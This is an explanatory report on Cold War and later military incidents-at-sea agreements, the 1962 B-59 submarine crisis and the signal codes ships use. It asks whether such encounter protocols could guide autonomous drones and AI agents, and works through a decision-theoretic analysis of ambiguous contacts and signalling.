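# Encounter Protocols for Autonomous Agents: Military Incident Agreements as a Model

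## Unplanned encounters and why states made rules for them

Warships and military aircraft of rival states keep meeting on and over the high seas, mostly without planning to. Since 1972 governments have agreed rules for these meetings, starting with the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) between the United States and the Soviet Union. INCSEA covers how the two sides' ships and aircraft behave near each other, what signals they use and how the two navies discuss incidents afterward. It is an encounter protocol, meaning an agreed set of signals, permitted and forbidden actions, and follow-up steps for unplanned meetings. Engineers are now building ships, aircraft and software that act with little human supervision and also encounter unfamiliar parties. Researchers have asked whether the naval rules could serve as a model for these machines.

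Ten years before INCSEA, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers hunted a Soviet diesel submarine called B-59 in the western Atlantic. It was one of four submarines that had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying a nuclear-tipped torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. The Navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves without attacking them, so it needed a way to signal a submerged crew. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes the method that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved, which was to drop practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades. The President's brother noted that the few minutes when McNamara explained this to President Kennedy were "the time of greatest worry to the President".

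Washington told Moscow what the charges would mean. In a notice of 24 October (National Security Archive, 2012), it described "four or five harmless explosive sound signals" and asked any submarine that heard them to surface on an easterly course. The State Department passed the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but it is unclear whether it reached the submarines. The captains said decades later that they had never received it. According to a National Security Archive chronology that follows a book by an American veteran of the hunt, Soviet headquarters relayed it on 25 October.

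At 16:59 on 27 October the destroyer *Beale* dropped practice charges near B-59, and half an hour later the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, said it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat it with a sledgehammer. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50 degrees and officers fainting in the bad air. He says the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and shouted that the war might already have started. By Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, then conferred with two other officers and decided to surface. The captains of the other submarines do not believe he gave that order.

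A second scare came after the submarine surfaced. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, stood on the conning tower with Savitsky and later recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. In *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, the historian Serhii Plokhy gives a slightly different account, in which an American plane dropped incendiaries to light the scene for its cameras. Savitsky thought the submarine was under attack. According to the National Security Archive (2022), he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. During the delay, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back.

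Some details of this account are better supported than others. The evidence for the torpedo order comes from men who did not witness the exchange on the tower, one of them the captain of a different submarine. Arkhipov did witness it, and in his one public talk he mentioned a nuclear weapon only to complain about a newspaper headline. But he did confirm the misreading. Savitsky's instructions allowed him to fire conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or in case of an armed attack. The decision therefore depended on one question, which Arkhipov puts this way in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*: "is the fire from the aircraft cannon an armed attack or not?"

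An explosion beside a submarine's hull is an ambiguous contact, meaning an approach, probe or message that fits both a harmless and a hostile purpose. It could be a request to surface or a failed first attempt to sink the boat, and calmer officers would have had the same trouble telling which. According to Orlov's account, before B-59 came up, its crew sent a sonar signal that international navigation rules defined as "submarine surfacing", and the pursuing ships slowed down. Both navies had learned that signal beforehand, and it worked at once, whereas the one Washington had announced on its own three days earlier did not.

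If Savitsky had fired, the cause would have been a deliberate American act, but the Navy had not foreseen how that act would affect the submarine's crew. This is called inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody planned, such as a collision or a fault that launches a torpedo. B-59 came close to both. Burr and Blanton report that Orlov feared an accident among exhausted men and failing machinery more than an unauthorised launch. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but the remedies differ. Ships can avoid collisions by keeping farther apart, but they need better signals to avoid misunderstandings.

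### How the 1972 agreement came about

The scare produced no naval agreement, and encounters became more common through the 1960s. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of his account, the historian David Winkler attributes the increase to the Vietnam War and the Soviet naval build-up that followed the crisis, which put many more American and Soviet ships in the same waters. Aircraft made close passes, ships bumped one another, and crews on both sides made threatening runs. In *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's later book, Bogart observes that the two navies confronted each other all the time, while the armies seldom did.

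On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber flew low past the American carrier *Essex* and crashed into the sea (accounts differ on whether it was the North Sea or the Norwegian Sea). Station HYPO's *The time a Soviet TU-16 (BADGER) bomber crashed into the sea* (2026) describes what Commander Russ Dickens saw from a patrol plane on the catapult. He was wondering why the crew had told him to wait when he looked up and saw the top ten feet of the bomber's tail, marked with a red star, pass in front of him. The crash was unintended, but Moscow could easily have suspected that gunners on the *Essex* had shot the bomber down, and such a suspicion could start an accidental escalation.

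The American and Soviet navies had held informal discussions since 1966, and in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed formal talks on preventing incidents. Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, found that American overtures went unanswered throughout that year. In August, Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, wrote to the Pentagon about the risk and about Moscow's apparent lack of interest.

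The Soviet government accepted in November 1970, and in 1971 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that Soviet diplomats had formally requested consultations. Delegations met in Moscow that October and in Washington the following May. On 25 May 1972, four years to the day after the bomber crashed, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed INCSEA at the Moscow summit. It was part of a group of agreements that also covered space, health, the environment and commerce. The American ambassador had written of "something like an 'era of good feeling'".

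Danger alone does not explain the timing, because the danger was at least ten years old. Bahney and colleagues conclude that the agreement needed détente, the easing of superpower relations in the early 1970s. The dates fit that conclusion, since acceptance came more than two and a half years after the American offer and signature followed eighteen months later. This is only one case, though, and the near misses did at least lead American officials to keep asking.

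The agreement also provided for a yearly review, and the first took place in Washington in May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel instructed the American team not to brag or fish for secrets, and to admit that the Russians might be right, since both sides could see the foolishness of "games of chicken". The talks led to a protocol protecting merchant ships.

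### Confidence-building and arms control

At the same Moscow summit, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement limiting strategic arms. Arms control of this kind restricts the weapons a state may have, which raises the problem of counting the other side's. INCSEA, by contrast, was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step such as notification or a rule of conduct that makes a rival's behaviour easier to predict without limiting its forces.

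The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts confidence-building measures into four groups. States can exchange information, exchange observers or allow inspections, set "rules of the road" for military operations, or accept restraints on how their forces operate and how ready for war they are. These restraints come close to arms control, but they limit the use of forces rather than their size. INCSEA belongs mainly with the rules of the road. Its text commits both parties to stated rules, so it does not fit very well with some writers' description of confidence-building measures as non-binding. No outside body enforces the rules, and each side follows them because it expects to benefit.

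This makes the measures easy to accept and easy to break. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites a March 2023 incident over the Black Sea in which Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, collided with it and caused it to crash. CNAS judges that rules of conduct probably would not have prevented this, because a state that wants to violate them can. The rules help when both sides want to avoid a fight and fear starting one by accident.

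Other governments thought that worth having. The main agreements after INCSEA are these:

- 1973: The United States and the Soviet Union add the protocol on merchant ships.
- 1989: The same two states sign the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, on border entry, lasers, interference with command networks and areas of special caution.
- By 1991: Eleven more NATO members, Britain, France and Turkey among them, have their own incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union, which the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists.
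- 1998: The United States and China sign a maritime consultation agreement. It borrows much from INCSEA, the U.S. Naval Institute notes, but omits the special signals.
- 2014: The navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium adopt the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a non-binding code of manoeuvres and signals.
- 2014: The American and Chinese defence ministries conclude a memorandum on safe air and sea encounters, with a supplement on air-to-air encounters in 2015.

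### Three kinds of machine

The negotiators of these agreements had human crews in mind. Autonomous machines now operate in at least three settings, and the naval model fits some better than others.

Uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines are the closest to the original case. They move through the same waters and airspace as everyone else, though a person may be steering them remotely. A crew that meets one cannot tell by looking whether a human or a program will respond. CNAS therefore asks whether such craft should signal how autonomous they are, and whether they need a way to show that their operators have lost control of them.

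States also operate inside their own and other people's computer networks, and can use AI agents there. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little supervision. Contact in a network can be at least as ambiguous as contact at sea. Alexander Klimburg, who argues for the naval model in the paired essays of Bahney and colleagues, points out that a defender who finds an intruder may be unable to tell espionage from preparation for war. His opponents answer that two intruders who meet on a network are unlikely to do any material harm, so there is much less to escalate.

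Firms also send out commercial agents to buy, book, negotiate or collect data, and these agents deal with the agents of other firms. A single encounter seldom threatens anyone's life, but it can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a seller's agent receives a thousand quick requests from an agent it has never met. The requests might come from a customer's software comparing prices, or from an attacker looking for a security flaw. The seller's agent has to respond either way, and two private firms have no channel like the one between navies for sorting out a mistake.

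### What a protocol has to contain

In all three settings, an encounter protocol needs four parts: identification, signalling, rules of action, and repair afterwards. The B-59 encounter was deficient in all four.

Identification tells each party whom it has met. When the American destroyers questioned the surfaced submarine by flashing light, its crew gave the *Cony* one name, the *Murray* another, and the *Bache* and *Barry* a third, according to the National Security Archive's chronology. Somebody had scratched the number off the conning tower, leaving it illegible. Signalling lets the parties state what they are doing and what they want. As the practice charges showed, this requires signals that both parties have learned in advance, and a way to get those signals to the people who will need them.

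Rules of action forbid certain moves whatever their purpose. In 1962 no agreement between the American and Soviet navies kept aircraft from flying low over a conning tower or destroyers from cutting across a submarine's bow. INCSEA later restricted such behaviour. These rules also make encounters easier to interpret, since a captain who sees a forbidden manoeuvre has better reason to suspect hostile intent. Repair takes place after the ships have parted, through a complaint, an explanation and perhaps a change to the rules. No repair followed the B-59 encounter. The Soviet commanders kept it secret for decades, and the Americans did not learn how their signals had sounded inside the submarine. Under INCSEA, the two navies report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year.

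The B-59 incident gives reasons both to expect and to doubt that these four parts would work when software reads the signal and picks the response. Arkhipov had not been told what the cannon fire meant and worked it out by watching where the shells went. A machine could not follow an instruction to fire only "in case of an armed attack" until somebody had specified what an attack looks like. But software would not faint from the heat or forget the signal book as a human crew might, and it could have applied a machine-readable notice immediately, provided the communications worked (on B-59 they mostly did not).

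Specialists have not settled whether incident agreements are a good model for autonomous agents. CNAS considers uncrewed craft in the Indo-Pacific a promising area for new measures, while Bahney and his co-authors think INCSEA is a poor model for cyberspace even if the politics were to improve. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed, by the American account, to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. She treats both as confidence-building measures because they don't limit either country's AI or provide for verification. The channel could help repair the damage after an incident, but it would not give a patrol drone, or an agent inside somebody else's network, rules for identifying itself or deciding what to do next.

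## What the agreements tell a commander to do

INCSEA has ten short articles, most of them orders that each government agrees to pass on to its captains and pilots. Later agreements kept this form and filled some of INCSEA's gaps.

### The 1972 agreement, article by article

Article I defines the craft that the rules cover, and its definitions of warships and aircraft require a crew. A warship is a ship that bears its nation's markings, sails under a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew" under naval discipline, wording the negotiators borrowed from the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas. An aircraft is any "manned" military craft except a spacecraft, so a drone falls outside the agreement. An uncrewed ship might still be covered as a naval auxiliary, a category that includes tankers and supply ships, because that definition mentions a flag but no crew. Norway and Russia later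 extended their own 1990 agreement to remotely operated craft, according to High North News' *Norway and Russia Sign Updated Agreement on Security at Sea*.

Article II requires captains to observe the letter and spirit of the collision regulations (COLREGs), the international rules on how every vessel must steer and what lights and sound signals it must use to avoid collisions. American and Soviet officers had learned these rules as cadets and already agreed, for example, on which of two crossing ships gives way. The negotiators could therefore spend the rest of the text on things warships do to each other that merchant ships don't.

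A ship shadowing a rival can fully obey the COLREGs and still be a nuisance, for instance by taking up a position from which the rules oblige the other ship to give way. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, explains that Article III also requires ships on surveillance to keep "at a distance which avoids the risk of collision" and forbids them to embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching. In sailors' usage, to embarrass a ship is to leave it short of room to manoeuvre. Under the article, surveillance is normal, and a captain has no right to make a shadower leave.

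Article III also protects formations, meaning groups of ships that sail and turn together. A ship that meets a formation must not hinder its movements, and formations must not manoeuvre through busy waters where official traffic lanes are in force. Ships must stay clear of a vessel that is launching or landing aircraft, or taking on fuel and stores from another ship, because it has to hold a steady course and cannot easily dodge. Interference with such vessels had caused trouble in the past. Pedrozo (2012) describes an American destroyer manoeuvring to stop Soviet ships from disrupting flight operations on the carrier *Hornet*.

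The same article forbids three acts. A ship may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship of the other side. It may not launch objects toward that ship or shine a searchlight on its bridge, where the glare would blind the people steering. A captain with no hostile plans gives up very little by obeying, while the captain of the other ship cannot tell a pretend attack from the first seconds of a real one. Bahney and colleagues also list two other acts among the threats that INCSEA regulates: opening a bomber's bomb-bay doors near a ship and using fire-control radar against it. This radar tracks a target so that weapons can hit it, though the clause does not name it. Article III also requires ships exercising with a submerged submarine to show the standard signal for it, so that others nearby know it is there.

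Article IV applies similar rules to pilots, who must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them in a hazardous way.

Articles V and VI cover timely warnings. A ship in sight of the other side must signal before it starts launching or landing aircraft. Aircraft flying in darkness show navigation lights when they can. A government planning anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test, broadcasts a notice to mariners, as a rule three to five days ahead.

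The last four articles are administrative. They cover reports through naval attachés, how long the agreement lasts, the yearly review and a question the negotiators left open. They could not agree on a number to define "well clear", so Article X set up a committee to study "the practical workability of concrete fixed distances" between ships and aircraft. The two governments never settled on a figure. A fixed distance would have been easy to check afterward, but a gap that is safe for two slow ships in daylight may be far too small for a carrier turning at speed in fog. A fixed distance would also have let any ship push a shadower back to where it could see less.

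The 1973 protocol closed a gap found in the first review. INCSEA protected only naval vessels, so a destroyer could train its guns on a freighter without violating it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side pledged in the protocol not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The protocol also bars ships and aircraft from dropping objects dangerously close to those ships, and the governments agreed to inform their merchant fleets about the rules. Merchant captains took on no new duties toward warships.

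### What later agreements added

The superpowers extended this approach to their other forces sixteen years later. General Mikhail Moiseyev and Admiral William Crowe, the two countries' most senior officers, signed the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1990) covers armies, air forces, border troops and the US Coast Guard as well as navies, and deals with four situations.

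The longest procedure is for a force that strays across a border by mistake or in an emergency. The intruders must keep trying to make radio contact, and the other side must give them instructions. The intruders then leave or go to a designated place. There they can contact their attaché or consul, and their hosts must look after them, protect their equipment and help them repair it so they can go home. These rules apply even if the other side didn't know they were coming. But the procedure is only for accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* reports that American and Soviet officials said the pact was not aimed at incidents like the Soviet shooting-down of a South Korean airliner in 1983.

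Anyone about to use a laser that could injure people or damage equipment nearby must first try to warn the other force. Anyone who believes the other force is pointing such a laser at them must immediately try to contact it and ask it to stop. The force that receives the complaint must investigate and, if its laser could do harm, switch it off. Neither force has to prove intent or admit to anything. Most of the incidents-at-sea agreements that other NATO members later signed with Moscow ban harmful lasers and the firing of signal rockets toward ships, according to Raynova.

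The agreement treats interference with command networks nearly the same way as dangerous lasers. This part is the closest to the report's later question about computer networks. The agreement defines interference as any action that hampers, interrupts or limits the signals and systems through which a force controls its people and equipment, whether the cause is deliberate jamming or a badly tuned transmitter. However, a force that suspects a dangerous laser "shall" get in touch, while a force that detects interference "may". The text does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that a complaint about interference reveals what the complaining side can detect and which of its systems are affected, and neither military wanted a duty to disclose that.

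Finally, either government can propose a special caution area, a region where both sides have forces and the risk of a clash is high, and the other can decline. Inside an agreed area, commanders have to keep communications open and avoid hampering each other in ways that could cause harm. Either side can end the arrangement by giving notice. The governments can therefore apply strict rules in one tense place without accepting them everywhere.

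The definitions in this agreement no longer mention a crew. A ship is "any warship or auxiliary ship" and an aircraft is "any military aircraft", again excluding spacecraft. A drone therefore counts as equipment, and blinding its cameras with a laser could count as damage. The procedures, however, assign almost every duty to "personnel", and a footnote defines a commander as "the individual with authority to command or lead" the craft. The negotiators seem not to have considered a drone that strays over a border because its software fails. Its operators could still make the radio calls from their base, but nobody would be on the spot to follow directions to a landing place or call the consulate.

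The Pacific navies adopted CUES at Qingdao in April 2014. It is an agreement among a group of navies rather than two rivals, and it requires less of them. gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* reports that the draft Reuters obtained describes CUES as "not legally binding" and as a coordinated means of communication. Like a handbook, it lists English-language terms and coloured flares for different situations, and MarineLink adds that it covers safe speeds and distances and what to do when a ship becomes disabled. As in 1972, commanders judge the distances themselves. Ships make first contact by radio on a common calling channel, then use short coded phrases whose meanings are printed in the book, so two officers need very little English to communicate.

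CUES updates INCSEA's list of acts to avoid. The list includes aiming guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radars at others (INCSEA did not name the radar), firing rockets or other objects toward them, illuminating a bridge or cockpit, using lasers harmfully, and performing aerobatics near ships. The wording is softer than INCSEA's, however, and lists these as acts a prudent commander "might generally avoid". Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* quotes a US Pacific Fleet official who expected the code to make navies communicate more but also said that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble". CUES has a version number, and according to its opening page, its contents will change as navies learn from using it.

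The US-China memorandum followed in November 2014, after a confrontation involving the American cruiser *Cowpens* in December 2013 and a dangerous jet encounter in August 2014. It applies the COLREGs and CUES to meetings between the two countries' warships. The supplement of September 2015 covers aircraft and says pilots should keep a safe separation, fly predictably and communicate by radio. It also advises aircrews against uncivil language and unfriendly gestures, which are also signals that the other pilot has to interpret.

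The table compares the four.

| | INCSEA (1972) and protocol (1973) | Dangerous Military Activities Agreement (1989) | CUES (2014) | US-China memorandum (2014) and supplement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Navies of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, including those of the United States, China and Japan | American and Chinese defence ministries |
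| **Legal force** | Binding | Binding, with six months' notice to leave | Not binding | Not binding |
| **Platforms covered** | Warships, naval auxiliaries, crewed military aircraft; merchant ships protected from 1973 | Ships, aircraft and ground equipment, with no mention of crew | Naval ships and naval aircraft | Warships and military aircraft |
| **Signals** | COLREGs, International Code of Signals, special signals | Listed radio frequencies, the 1972 special signals, aviation signals for interceptions | Radio procedure, coded phrases, English terms, coloured flares | CUES at sea; radio and aviation signals in the air |
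| **Acts forbidden or discouraged** | Simulated attacks, launching objects at ships, lighting up bridges, aerobatics over ships | Harmful laser use, harmful interference with command networks, hampering forces in special caution areas | INCSEA's list plus fire-control radar and lasers | Much as CUES; for aircrews, also reckless flying and rude gestures |
| **Follow-up** | Reports through naval attachés, yearly review | Reports through defence attachés, yearly Joint Military Commission | No procedure for individual incidents; the symposium revises the text | Yearly assessment by the two militaries |

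### A destroyer meets a shadowing frigate

These agreements are most concrete in their signals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *International Code of Signals* (2020), the American edition of the book that ships of all nations use, has an appendix of 52 supplementary signals for American and Russian naval vessels. Each signal is a pair of letters and a number, which ships can send by flag, flashing light or radio. Each has a complete meaning, so the receiver can look up the phrase without working out any grammar.

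In this invented example, which uses real signals, an American destroyer is heading east across the Norwegian Sea when a Russian frigate comes up from behind, matches its speed and stays there. The destroyer plans to launch a helicopter within the hour.

1. **Contact.** The destroyer sends YY 1, "I would like to establish communications with you on Channel 16", the radio channel on which ships call one another. The frigate should answer by voice, or send ZL 1 to show that it has received and understood the message.
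2. **Intentions.** The destroyer sends SL 2, which requests the frigate's course, speed and passing intention. A useful reply would be RT 7 followed by 10, meaning that the frigate will approach on the starboard side to a distance of ten hundred metres. The destroyer acknowledges with ZL 1. The frigate has not asked for permission and does not need it.
3. **Warning of a manoeuvre.** The destroyer has to turn into the wind for its helicopter. It sends RU 2 with the number 5 (it will begin a port turn in about five minutes), then UY 1 with the course on which it will launch. The frigate should acknowledge. From this point it has a specific duty not to hinder the launch.
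4. **Objection.** Instead the frigate speeds up, draws ahead and starts to edge across the destroyer's bow. The destroyer sends MH 1, "Request you not to cross my course ahead of me". The frigate should acknowledge and turn away, or explain why it can't. PJ 3, for example, means that it has a steering casualty, a fault in its steering gear.
5. **No answer.** The destroyer sends ZL 2, "Do you understand? Request acknowledgment", and repeats the message by light and by voice. Under the COLREGs it can also give five short blasts on its whistle, the standard signal for a ship that does not understand what another is doing.
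6. **Action and report.** If the frigate keeps coming, the destroyer slows or turns to avoid a collision, even though an overtaking ship is supposed to keep clear. The crew records times, positions and photographs. The navy then raises the matter through the attaché and, if necessary, at the yearly review.

The last step depends on crews filing reports. In a 2022 message, the U.S. Navy told its commands that they were underreporting incidents with Russian forces and that this weakened the Navy's position in the yearly talks.

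At first, the destroyer's captain can conclude little from the silence in step five. The frigate's signalman may have missed the light, the radio may be on the wrong channel, or the officer on watch may still be looking up the signal in the code book. The Russian captain may also have heard every word and decided, or been ordered, not to reply. None of the agreements makes silence a sign of hostility. The 1989 agreement treats a failure of radio contact as a danger in itself. People who cannot get through or make themselves understood must try visual signals and also contact others in their own forces, who can then reach the other government by a separate route.

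Until the frigate acknowledges, the captain has to assume that it does not know about the turn or the helicopter, and must steer accordingly. This does not require a judgement about the frigate's motives. Flag signals can tell the sender more. A ship that sees a hoist raises its answering pennant halfway, and raises it to the top only when it has understood the message, so the sender can tell whether the other ship has not seen the hoist or is still working out what it means. If a ship raises the pennant to the top and then turns across the sender's bow, that is much worse than turning without having answered, because it rules out the innocent explanation that the message never arrived.

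The captain can learn more from other behaviour. If the frigate's gun begins to swing toward the destroyer, the Russian crew can easily explain the movement by sending UY 10, which means "I am testing my gun systems". Article III forbids aiming guns at a passing ship whether or not the crew sends the signal. But if the crew keeps the gun pointed at the destroyer and doesn't send the signal, it has passed up an easy chance to reassure the American captain, who may reasonably give that some weight.

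A few signals do specify a consequence for failing to respond. The same appendix includes warnings that Russian warships give to foreign vessels in Russian waters. The men of B-59 would have recognized the one for a submerged submarine, which is two series of three explosions, with one minute between explosions and three minutes between the series. It means that the submarine must surface at once, and that the Russians will use force if it has not surfaced within ten minutes. The whole pattern takes about seven minutes to hear. The method is much the same as the one McNamara approved in 1962, but it now includes an explicit threat and is printed in a signal book that foreign navies can study before they sail.

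Small coding errors can still cause trouble. In the ordinary international code, ZL without a number means that a signal has been received but *not* understood. On the American-Russian list, ZL 1 means that it has been received and understood. The international code has a prefix, YV 1, to show that the groups that follow come from a local code, and an experienced signalman would probably spot the mistake from context anyway. A program that read the letters but lost the digit would miss it unless its designers had provided for the case. The list also gives distances in hundreds of "meters (yards)", although the two units differ by about 9 per cent. That difference matters little to a captain judging distance by eye, but it matters more to software deciding whether another ship has violated the agreement.

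### Why the texts are short

Part of the explanation is that naval staff negotiated INCSEA. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* reports that they did so in two sessions of nine days each and treated it as a practical discussion. They had recent examples, including two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers in April 1970 and October 1971. Because they handled ships for a living, they already knew why a searchlight in the eyes is dangerous and did not need the treaty to explain it.

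The agreements also leave out what the two sides could not settle. INCSEA applies on and over the high seas, so the two sides did not have to agree on which coastal waters belonged to whom. The 1989 agreement explicitly leaves rights of navigation and self-defence unchanged. INCSEA has no rules for encounters between submarines, at American insistence, which is a large omission given what happened in 1962. Submarines depend on hiding, so a rule requiring them to signal each other would have defeated their purpose.

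Disputes left out of an agreement can still cause incidents. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ships that were exercising what Washington regarded as a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit through another state's territorial sea. INCSEA could not settle who was allowed to be there, so the two governments had to negotiate a separate statement on the law of passage. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, that statement still left open the old conflict between fixed distances and general rules of conduct.

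Building on familiar rules also helped in practice, because a watch officer with two minutes to react will fall back on habit, and officers form their habits by using the COLREGs and the international code with every ferry and fishing boat they meet. The special signals needed to cover only what those rules left out. Familiar rules made it easier for new parties to join, too. The NATO members that signed their own agreements with Moscow copied the American text with small changes, and CUES could rely on every participating navy already knowing the COLREGs.

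The agreements' brevity is a problem mainly for anyone who wants to program a machine to follow them. The signals would transfer fairly easily, since they are already a short table of codes and meanings, but the rules of conduct would not. "Well clear", "embarrassing" and "the greatest caution and prudence" work because officers on both sides have spent years at sea learning roughly what other officers mean by them. Lawyers could not have fitted that understanding into ten articles, and programmers would have to write down much of it. Even human crews need to keep it fresh, and a ship can use one signal on the American-Russian list, ZF 1, to invite another ship to practise the rest.

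## How an agent should read an ambiguous contact

A captain being followed by a silent frigate can judge from experience how worried to be, but a program needs an explicit rule. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple one based on how likely the contact is to be hostile and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When suspicion is strong enough

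Call the probability that the contact is hostile q. The agent can act against the contact, for instance by blocking it or firing on it, or it can leave the contact alone. Acting against a harmless contact costs C_false, and ignoring an attack costs C_miss. To keep things simple, correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − q) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is q × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

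q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack and a false alarm would be equally bad, the agent should act when the probability of an attack is above one half. If a missed attack would be much worse, the agent should act on fairly weak suspicion, even though it will usually be wrong.

Suppose an uncrewed patrol vessel meets unknown craft, and 5% of them are hostile. One of them turns toward the vessel and speeds up. Hostile craft approach like this 80% of the time and harmless ones 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

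q = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17

Suppose a false alarm does 20 units of harm and a missed attack does 100. The vessel acts when the probability that the other craft is hostile exceeds 20/120, or about 0.167. The unrounded estimate is 0.174, so the vessel acts, although the odds are nearly five to one that the other craft is harmless.

If the designers had estimated the share of hostile craft at 4.7% instead of 5%, the vessel would have done nothing. Nobody knows such a figure that precisely, because real attacks are rare and provide little data. Two companies could fit identical sensors, make slightly different guesses and build vessels that respond to the same approach in opposite ways.

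The harm from each kind of mistake is also hard to estimate, and engineers can't do it alone, because the harm from a false alarm includes whatever the other government does next. On B-59, a mistaken launch of the nuclear torpedo could have started a nuclear war, while missing a real attack would have meant losing one submarine. If the first mistake is a hundred times worse than the second, the threshold for firing is about a 0.99 probability of attack. Savitsky would have needed to be nearly certain, and cannon fire over the conning tower at night was not enough evidence for that.

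### What an agreed signal changes

Now add an agreed signal to the protocol, such as a message giving the sender's course and how close it will pass. Say that 90% of harmless craft send it and 10% of hostile craft do, whichever way they approach. Out of 1,000 craft, 230 make the worrying approach, and they divide like this:

| | Harmless | Hostile | Probability of being hostile (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
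| **Sends the signal** | 171 | 4 | about 0.02 |
| **Stays silent** | 19 | 36 | about 0.65 |
| **All that approach** | 190 | 40 | about 0.17 |

The vessel now acts only against craft that don't signal. It raises 19 false alarms and misses 4 attacks, for a combined loss of 780. Without the signal, it acted against all 230 craft, and its 190 false alarms produced a loss of 3,800.

Hostile craft can fake the signal. As more of them do, q for a craft that signals rises, and it crosses the threshold when about 86% of hostile craft are faking. Beyond that point, the vessel goes back to acting against craft that signal as well as those that don't. The figure is so high because hostile craft are rare. Even if half of them fake the signal, only about one in ten craft that send it is hostile.

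When half the attackers fake the signal, the vessel is still right to trust it on average, but 20 attacks per 1,000 craft get through instead of 4. And 86% offers little protection against attackers who learn, because if faking works and has no downside, nearly all of them will eventually do it.

The signal also makes the 19 silent but harmless craft look more hostile. Some may have a broken radio, and others may belong to an owner who never joined the agreement. Before the signal existed, raising the loss from a false alarm from 20 to 25 would have raised the threshold to 0.2, and the vessel would have let them pass. Now that loss would have to be about 190 before the vessel held back. Silence becomes more suspicious as more harmless craft send the signal. If 99% of them sent it, the vessel would put the probability that a silent craft was hostile at about 0.95.

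A machine that follows this arithmetic will treat silence as a sign of hostility, which the naval agreements do not. To prevent this, its designers would have to add a step, such as trying a second channel, or give less weight to silence from craft that may lack the equipment to reply.

### Cheap and costly signals

Game theorists call a message like "I am harmless" cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and remains free to do anything afterward. A costly signal makes the sender give something up. It distinguishes harmless contacts from attackers if an attacker would lose more by sending it than it could gain from the deception.

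Suppose the protocol requires an approaching craft to stop its engines two miles out and wait. This would delay a survey drone by ten minutes, but it would deprive an attacker of speed and surprise, which may be most of its advantage. The same requirement would be useless against an attacker that only wanted to watch from two miles away, so designers have to choose the burden with a particular threat in mind. They must also keep it light enough for honest craft to bear, or compliance will distinguish rich owners from poor ones instead of honest craft from attackers.

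Most of the naval signals take little effort to send, and a Russian frigate can flash a code group and then do something else. The signals are still useful, partly because an officer can check many of them within minutes. If a ship announces a port turn in five minutes, the officer can see whether it turns. Lying also has consequences when the other navy brings it up at the yearly review. And two ships trying not to collide have no reason to mislead each other about which way they will turn.

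Software agents that meet only once may have none of these supports. Like ships and aircraft, they also face spoofing, in which somebody sends a false identity, position or signal to mislead others. A cryptographic signature can show who sent a message, but the sender may still be lying about its plans.

### Reciprocal fear

The unknown craft may be making the same calculation about the patrol vessel, and it may become hostile because it expects an attack. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the craft as either hostile or harmless from the start.

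The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). A homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner knows this, and the burglar knows that he knows. Schelling asked whether such compounding fears could make a small initial chance of attack grow through a "multiplier" effect, even between two perfectly rational players.

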